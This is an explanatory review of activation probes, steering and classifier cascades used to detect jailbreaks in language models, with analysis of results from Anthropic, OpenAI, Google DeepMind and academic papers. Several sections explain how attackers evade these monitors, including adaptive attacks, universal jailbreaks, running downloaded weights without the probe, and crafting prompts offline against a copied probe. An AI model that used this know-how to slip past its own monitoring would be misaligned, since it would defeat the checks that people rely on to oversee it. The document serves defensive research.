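Nikolenko and colleagues don't explain why the trend is upward on Gemma. Differences in refusal training are an unlikely cause, because they used base versions of both Llama and Gemma, which have had no chat or safety training. The logit lens is a more plausible cause. It applies the output matrix to activations that the remaining layers would normally transform first. They acknowledge that this can distort the probabilities, and the distortion could differ between model families. Repeating the test with a lens trained for each layer would show whether the difference between Llama and Gemma remains.

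The choice of layer is also not fully settled. Nikolenko and colleagues chose a depth of 69% because it did best on average across the same three models. Depth hardly mattered on Llama, where monotonicity already reached 0.931 at layer 4, but on Gemma τ fell to 0.458 at the final layer, slightly worse than chance. The researchers set no threshold for any model, so their results can't show whether a threshold chosen on one model would work on another.

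When Nikolenko and colleagues used a harder set of harmless prompts, the harmless half of JailbreakBench, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma. An operator who used these prompts to choose the sign would probably choose the opposite one. The researchers attribute the drop to wording and topics that resemble those of harmful requests, such as "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials."

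Prompt length could be another reason. The paper's appendix defines monotonicity differently, as the share of the total movement in entropy that is upward. Suppose entropy falls by a net 4 over each of two prompts. In the short prompt, it rises by 3 and falls by 7, so the upward share is 30%. In the long prompt, it rises by 48 and falls by 52, so the share is 48%. A detector that looks for a low upward share would flag short prompts regardless of their content. AdvBench and JailbreakBench both consist of short requests, which would explain why the signal disappears when the two are compared. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with prompt length to future work. Their harmful prompts were also mostly plain requests without a jailbreak, so it isn't clear that the trend would hold under an actual attack.

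### Whether the signal depends on refusal training

Many internal defenses rely on a refusal direction, which a model can have only after refusal training. Labunets traced the direction through the published training stages of OLMo-2 1B, using 60 requests from AdvBench. The base model seldom refused, and removing the direction estimated from its activations changed almost nothing. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model refused nearly every request. Removing the direction now reduced refusals, and it reduced them much more at the later training stages.

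The directions estimated from the fine-tuned stage onward all pointed nearly the same way, so a steering vector from an early chat version of this model might still work on a later one. The same method would have found no working direction in the base model.

The wording of the refusals matters too. Labunets measures how varied their first tokens are with a quantity called stable rank, which for a set of first tokens is

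stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. The varied openings that made refusal harder to disable also spread the refusal signal over more directions in the middle and late layers.

This helps a developer who fears that someone will disable refusals by removing a direction, but it could hurt a defense that measures or adds only one direction, because a single direction would capture less of the signal. The effect on such defenses is a guess, since Labunets tested only removal, on a model with a billion parameters. Still, the result is a reason to expect that two models of the same size and design could need different defenses if their developers taught them to refuse in different words.

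A probe for harmful content might depend less on refusal training than a refusal direction does. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) fits probes to the answers of chat models, then runs them unchanged on the corresponding base models. The probes' AUROC was 0.717 on base Mistral and 0.700 on base Llama, compared with at least 0.97 on the chat models and data they were trained on. The paper concludes that the signal partly exists before safety training, which then amplifies it. Alternatively, the base model may represent harmful content just as clearly but along a somewhat different direction, which the chat model's probe would miss. Fitting a new probe to the base model would distinguish between these explanations.

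### Moving a fitted probe between models

The same paper compares the weights of probes fitted to Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.02, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Separately trained models have no shared coordinate system, so this could happen even if all four represented harm in an equivalent way. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016. The result therefore can't show whether the models represent harm differently, although the paper describes each model as discovering a different direction. It does show that an operator can't expect to copy a probe from one family to another, since the copied weights would be little better than random ones.

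Direct transfer is more promising between models with a common origin. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes for harmful requests in four model families. It fits the probes on a base model and runs them on two of its descendants, an ordinary chat model and a distilled reasoning model (one that learned to reason step by step by imitating a stronger model). The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests rotated by up to 35° from the base model to its descendants, yet the probes ranked prompts about as well on the descendants as on the base model.

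A probe can have a similar AUROC on a new model but catch far fewer harmful prompts at the low false positive rates a busy service needs. Suppose that the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are three standard deviations apart, and that activations vary equally in every direction. If the direction that separates the prompts rotates by 35° in the new model, the distance along the old probe's direction shrinks to cos 35°, or 82%, of its original value, which is about 2.5 standard deviations. The AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 75% to 55%.

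The study also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and that the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Even when a probe transfers, the operator still has to recalibrate it. Apart from AISA's test on GPT-OSS-20B, this is some of the only evidence on reasoning models. It covers only how these models process the user's request, not whether a probe can monitor the long chain of reasoning they write before answering.

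Hazimeh and colleagues moved their detector, ReFuse, between the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and LLaDA 1.5, which differ by one round of training.

| Protected model | Source of the probes | Attack success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-8B | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | LLaDA 1.5 | 4.3% | 17.2% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA 1.5 | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA-8B | 2.6% | 17.8% |

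On LLaDA 1.5, the borrowed probes stopped more attacks than the model's own probes, so the differences in attack success are probably mostly noise. On each model, the borrowed probes caused only three or four more refusals than the model's own, out of about 180 XSTest prompts. An operator could apparently keep using a probe after an update this small, at least until a refitted one was ready.

Transfer between models of different sizes would be more surprising. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that a safety direction from a 32-billion-parameter model made a 14-billion-parameter variant safer, and that transfer also worked in the other direction, with little loss of general ability. The strength of the effect varied, and the smaller model gained most from the larger one's direction. The method uses the direction to edit the model's weights permanently, but a detector could use the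 same kind of vector. The two models may have had enough training in common to share part of their coordinate system, so this result doesn't contradict the near-zero similarities between families.

There is less evidence on whether a defense still works after a customer fine-tunes the model it was fitted to. AISA worked on three models fine-tuned without safety training, but Song and colleagues fitted its probes to the fine-tuned versions. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the host would need to repeat at least the calibration, and ideally the attack tests.

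### Diffusion models and models that read images

Models with other designs have different activations for a defense to use. On diffusion models, ReFuse fits one probe to the average activation over the prompt and another to the average over the blanks the model will fill in. It combines the two scores using a weight and threshold chosen for each model.

On LLaDA-8B, DIJA, the attack that mixes blanks into the prompt, succeeded 63.4% of the time against the prompt probe but only 6.3% of the time against the probe on the blanks. When Hazimeh and colleagues used the same training prompts to refit the probes on Dream-7B, a separately developed diffusion model, those rates were 79.4% and 44.0%. Across all nine attacks, the average success rate against the probe on the blanks rose from 11.6% on LLaDA-8B to 32.4% on Dream-7B. So a defense that depends on a particular feature of diffusion models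 can still work much less well on another diffusion model, even with the same training prompts.

Vision-language models take both images and text, and can be attacked through either. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind AlphaSteer to these models. Like AlphaSteer, its method, NullSteer, leaves alone the directions that harmless inputs use. Most of the attacks tested changed an image's pixels to make the model comply with a harmful request. The table shows results for the attack with no limit on pixel changes and for a text-only attack. ASTRA is an earlier steering method.

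| Model | Image attack: none / ASTRA / NullSteer | Text attack: none / ASTRA / NullSteer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 53.6% / 9.1% / 7.3% | 58.2% / 9.1% / 8.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% / 15.5% / 13.3% | 81.8% / 30.9% / 28.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 53.6% / 12.4% / 10.3% | 92.7% / 14.6% / 13.5% |

Steering clearly reduced successful attacks on all three models. Its advantage over ASTRA is much less certain, because the gap on each model is only about two of the image test's 110 prompts.

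Zhu and colleagues computed new steering matrices for each model, so these results are for a defense refitted to each model. In their table on "transferability", they apply steering directions from one type of attack to another within the same model. They did reuse one setting across the two 13-billion-parameter models, steering layer 20 in both, but steered layer 14 in the smaller model. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both use versions of the Vicuna language model, however, so they were unlikely to need very different layers.

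NullSteer's explanation of why it leaves harmless answers intact is less convincing. Using more than about eight harmless activations to define the protected directions did not improve general ability further. Eight activations can protect at most eight directions out of thousands, whereas AlphaSteer used about 14,000 harmless prompts. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers very few harmless inputs. NullSteer still left XSTest scores almost unchanged, perhaps because the learned matrix responds mainly to features that the harmful examples had in common.

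A model that reads images can also fail to apply what it learned from text when the input includes an image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes directions from harmful text that a model refuses and adds them when the same model receives risky combinations of text and image. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, many of these directions made the model more likely to refuse. They generally also made it more likely to refuse harmless inputs, though at some layers the effect on risky inputs was larger. The directions transferred between kinds of input within a model, but each model still needed its own.

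### GAVEL and the meaning of "model-agnostic"

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) use "model-agnostic" in a narrower sense than direct transfer between models, which the term seems to imply. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* uses the same term to describe the GAVEL system, which its developers took to the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference.

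GAVEL replaces a broad category such as "cybercrime" with rules made from smaller concepts, which the paper calls cognitive elements. There are 23 of them, including making a threat, building trust, taxation and payment tools. The rule for a scam by a fake tax authority is

threaten AND taxation

and the rule for phishing is

create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information)

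To detect the concepts, the developer starts with about 300 short example texts for each. The software prompts the protected model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and records the outputs of the model's attention blocks as the model writes. A small neural network then learns to estimate which concepts are present from each new token's activations. During a conversation, the software keeps a list of every concept detected so far and checks it against the rules. If a rule matches, the software can stop the answer, replace it or steer the model.

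The example texts and the rules can be used with any model because they are only text. The same is true of any collection of labeled prompts for training a probe. But Rozenfeld and colleagues state that each model's owner has to collect its activations and train a new detector on them. They did this for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and found that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier signals.

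A company using GAVEL can change its policy by editing a rule, with no retraining as long as the detector already covers the concepts involved, and it can keep its rules when it changes models. Although its example texts were only in English, GAVEL also caught between 86% and 98% of misuse conversations in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested.

On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse, with a false positive rate close to zero. A classifier trained on the same activations, but with one label per kind of misuse, scored 0.97 and flagged 7% of harmless conversations. But GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the test conversations, so a shared style may have helped both detectors. On two outside collections, GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, far too many for a busy service, and 0.8% from DialogueSum.

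GAVEL's way of combining concepts over time may contribute to these false alarms. In most of the tests, a concept counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, even in a single token. A conversation in which a user asks about a tax return and later has the assistant write a threat for a novel's villain would therefore satisfy the tax scam rule. Unrelated concepts are more likely to both appear in a longer conversation, much as a detector that uses the maximum score is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that a shorter window might work better in some cases.

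### How large the tested models are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Labunets used one with a billion parameters, and the studies of entropy trends, diffusion models, image attacks and GAVEL used models with 4 to 13 billion. Wang and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion, and the results on new datasets were equally poor. None of these models is nearly as capable as the best systems of 2026.

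The results on larger commercial models, Claude and Gemini, come from the companies that built them. Anthropic's move from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is an example of refitting, but each company's results cover a single family of models. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests without access to the activations. They could run similar tests on the largest open models, though this would take much more hardware. Nikolenko and colleagues say their own signal might behave differently in larger models and reasoning models.

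## How do these defenses perform in deployed products and under expert attack?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report using activation-based detectors to protect their models. Their products attract more determined attackers than research benchmarks do, and the companies also pay or invite experts to try to break them. Anthropic has published the most detail, in its Constitutional Classifiers++ paper.

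### From the probe to the final score

The final system in that paper protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If it rises above the threshold, the software sends the exchange to an external classifier that Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and which reads the answer together with the prompt. The software then combines the two scores:

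final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

Suppose the combined system blocks anything that scores above 0. A chemistry student's question that scores 1 on the probe and −3 on the classifier gets a final score of −0.8, so the student receives an answer. If the probe's score were 4, the final score would be 0.85 and the system would block the answer, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. A low classifier score can therefore offset a moderately high probe score but not a very high one. This could affect scientists in particular, because in an earlier comparison the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many such requests the combined system blocks.

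An attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the classifier, so that threshold has to be low. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without affecting what users see. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

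The system uses less computation because it escalates few exchanges. An earlier version had no probe and screened all traffic with a small external classifier, which used about a third as much computation as the Haiku classifier. It passed roughly 10% of traffic on to the Haiku classifier. If the Haiku classifier takes 1 unit of computation to check an exchange, the earlier version used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. With a probe in front that takes almost no computation, the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction in the paper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

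Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different errors. This is somewhat surprising, because Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to match another text classifier's scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, a cascade with the probe in front stopped more attacks than running the Haiku classifier on every exchange, and used about a hundredth of the computation. The evidence of different errors comes only from jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the two detectors also raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

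### Four systems and a bounty for breaking them

Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on many forbidden questions. Each participant had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

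Language models graded the jailbroken answers. For each question, they listed key points from the answers of a model without safeguards, then counted how many of these a jailbroken answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions. Their main measure is the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, because some systems faced far more attempts than others.

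Of the four systems tested this way, the oldest checks prompts and answers with separate classifiers. The other three use exchange classifiers, which check each prompt and answer together.

| System | Relative compute | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
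| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cascade with a probe. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. No strategy succeeded against it on all eight questions, whereas four did against the separate classifiers and one did against the single exchange classifier.

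Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes reduced refusals by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper on the original system. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of that system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop came from something other than the three new methods. The system with the probe also refused more traffic than the two before it, although the researchers measured the systems at different times and users' requests may have differed.

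The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues reports different figures under the same name. Its main system is the cascade without a probe, which uses 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, has a refusal rate of 0.036% and was tested with over 560,000 red-teaming queries. The abstract mentions probes only as a technique the researchers explored. Results quoted for "Constitutional Classifiers++" may therefore belong to a system with no internal defense.

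### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can show

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but the rate depends on a single discovery. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would on average reveal

198,000 × 5 / 569,000 ≈ 1.74

vulnerabilities. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of finding one or none:

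e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48

A system that was no better than the cascade would therefore do this well about 48% of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. Adding it could even have made the system somewhat less robust, since a system with twice the cascade's vulnerability rate would still yield at most one vulnerability about 14% of the time.

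Even the comparison with the separate classifiers is inconclusive. At their rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in favor of the three newer systems would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

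These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they probably weren't. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many must have been automated or small variations on the same idea. Related attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which makes an unusually low count more likely to occur by chance.

The rounds also differed in other ways. Starting with the cascade round, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions, and offered more money for strategies that worked on many questions. The cascade without a probe protected Claude Opus 4 and the one with a probe protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference in how readily the two models refuse could also have affected the results.

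The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to discover, slightly less than the 33-hour average for the five found in the cascade without a probe, so it was not unusually hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, but that comparison favors a system with only one vulnerability, because the shortest of several times tends to be lower than a single time.

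Bounty hunters found no strategy that passed on all eight questions against the cascade with a probe, but this is also weaker evidence than it appears. They found none against the cascade without a probe either, and the conference abstract cites that result as a demonstration of protection against universal jailbreaks. But a footnote in the longer paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper describes no comparable expert attack on the version with a probe.

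Neither of the paper's experiments directly tests Anthropic's claim that probes are "harder to fool" because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The 7,000 exchanges came from attackers who were not trying to evade the probe, and the bounty tested the whole system rather than the probe alone. Anthropic had warned in an earlier study that probes might hold up less well than separate classifiers under direct attack.

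The evidence that probes save compute is much stronger than the evidence that they improve robustness. Replacing a separate first-stage classifier with a probe cut the system's total compute to an eighth, with no clear sign that the system became easier to break. That saving is a good reason to deploy a probe, even if its effect on robustness remains uncertain.

### Activation classifiers in GPT-5.6

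OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers to two of its three new models, Sol and Terra, but not to Luna, the cheapest. The classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is about to appear, the software stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for Sol and Terra.

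OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to help decide which conversations need closer inspection. For Sol and Terra, they work alongside an older text classifier to identify conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If either classifier flags a conversation, a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules reviews it and can block the answer. Anthropic also screens everything with a detector that uses little compute and checks what it flags with a model that uses more, but its detector looks for harmful content rather than the sensitive topics this part of OpenAI's system looks for.

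OpenAI tested the monitoring system on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples. These figures are for the whole system, and OpenAI gives no matching false positive rate, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers contribute. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but that they can also interfere with harmless use. To reduce the inconvenience, it lets users of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex retry a blocked prompt with a less capable model.

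The most serious test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system, working to block those specific jailbreaks. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks that the model carried out as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI expects further testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to those it reported.

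GPT-5.5, the previous model, did not have the new activation classifiers. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged. Experts could thus break both generations within hours, so adding the classifiers wasn't enough to stop them for long. The classifiers may still have had some effect, but this comparison can't isolate it because the testers' methods and the other safeguards may also have changed.

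OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the safeguards for the company's next model, Astra, build on those for GPT-5.6. The main improvement it reports is in the model's own training. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives no separate results for activation classifiers.

### Google's probes and what they don't stop

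Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed a successful deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. The paper doesn't give the probes' false positive rate on live traffic or describe what happens after one flags a prompt.

The paper's experiments do include a cascade. It used the probe's classification when the probe's score was very low or very high, and sent only the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the results was large. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the external classifier also checks the exchanges that the probe scores highest. Google's version saves the cost of those checks but cannot correct a false alarm when the probe's score is very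 high.

Kramár and colleagues are more cautious about robustness than Anthropic. They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks" and cite research arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. None of the detectors they tested handled publicly known jailbreaks well either. The only one that missed fewer than 1% of these jailbreaks also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

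The Anthropic and Google accounts cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show which defenses protect either company's later models. OpenAI's documents are the most recent evidence of activation-based detection in a product.

### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

A defense's result against one known attack can be misleading, as OpenAI's automated tests show. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards active, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the success rate fell to 0%. That figure applies only to this attack, and AISI still found other universal jailbreaks for the same model.

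Most published tests of a new detector use attacks that people built against an undefended model or an older defense. Those people had no reason to avoid a detector that didn't exist yet. This is a weakness in the tests, because real attackers can see that a prompt has failed, change it and try again.

Suppose a detector stops 99.5% of the prompts an attacker might try. On a fixed set of 1,000 attacks, about five would succeed, a success rate of 0.5%. An attacker who picks new prompts at random would need an average of 200 attempts to find one that works, which would take less than two hours at the pace of Anthropic's red-teamers. An attacker who learns from each failure would probably need fewer. If a prompt that works is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse it for many other requests until the developer blocks it.

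Derya and Sunar cite research on Llama, Claude and GPT models as evidence that tests without adaptive attacks systematically overestimate robustness. Researchers have also evaded defenses that monitor activations. Derya and Sunar broke JBShield, a detector that had reportedly reduced attack success to 0% in some settings.

They also attacked RTV, the detector they proposed in its place, with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This result is better evidence for RTV than its detection rate on older attacks. Still, the inventors of a defense have less incentive than outsiders to keep looking for a way past it. A service with many attackers also couldn't ignore a 7% success rate.

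### What attackers can do with the weights

Access to a model's weights changes the problem in two ways. First, someone who runs their own copy can leave out the probe or the steering, because both depend on software that the operator runs alongside the model. An internal defense therefore can't stop the misuse of a model that anyone can download. It can protect a service that hosts such a model, but users who want to avoid the defense don't have to use that service.

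Second, the model's weights help attackers prepare an attack on a hosted copy. They can inspect every activation and calculate how changing a prompt affects it, and they can test as many prompts as their hardware allows. If they also have the probe's weights, they can see exactly how it would score each prompt. If they don't, they could train a similar probe and hope that an attack on it also works on the original. They do all of this on their own computers, where the host can't see the failed attempts.

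Attackers who can only use a hosted model learn much less than those working offline, because they see only the answer or the refusal. Every attempt also leaves a record, and OpenAI can restrict or suspend an account that repeatedly asks for prohibited help, so the number of attempts matters more for these attackers.

AISI's access was in between. Its testers could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that checks flagged conversations, and they saw the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI notes that real attackers wouldn't have these labels, so an outsider might need much longer than a few hours to find the same jailbreaks. But outsiders can share their discoveries and keep trying for months.

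During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifier could work as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the whole system end to end, because even a perfect classifier offers no protection if that software fails.

### How serious is a successful jailbreak?

An attack success rate counts every success equally, even though some jailbreaks make the model much less capable than others do. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of capability in Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the more damaging attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

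The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreaks AISI found also appeared to preserve the model's abilities. Jailbreaks like these are much more dangerous than ones that leave the model close to guessing, but both kinds could have the same success rate.

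A jailbreak is also more dangerous when it works on many requests. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it prioritizes universal jailbreaks over those that work for a single task. If an attacker needs 50 harmful answers and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 50 on the first try is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The attacker could retry the failed steps, but retrying would take longer and give the company more chances to notice. A reliable universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty.

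A severity rating could record what the success rate leaves out, such as how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how much of the model's ability it preserves, and how much time and access an attacker needs to find it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it is working with industry partners to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic's red-teaming already measures part of a jailbreak's severity by checking how many of the eight questions it gets the model to answer and how detailed the answers are. OpenAI measures how many CyberGym tasks a jailbroken model can complete. A shared scale would make it easier to tell whether a vulnerability that one company calls high-risk is as serious as one reported by another.
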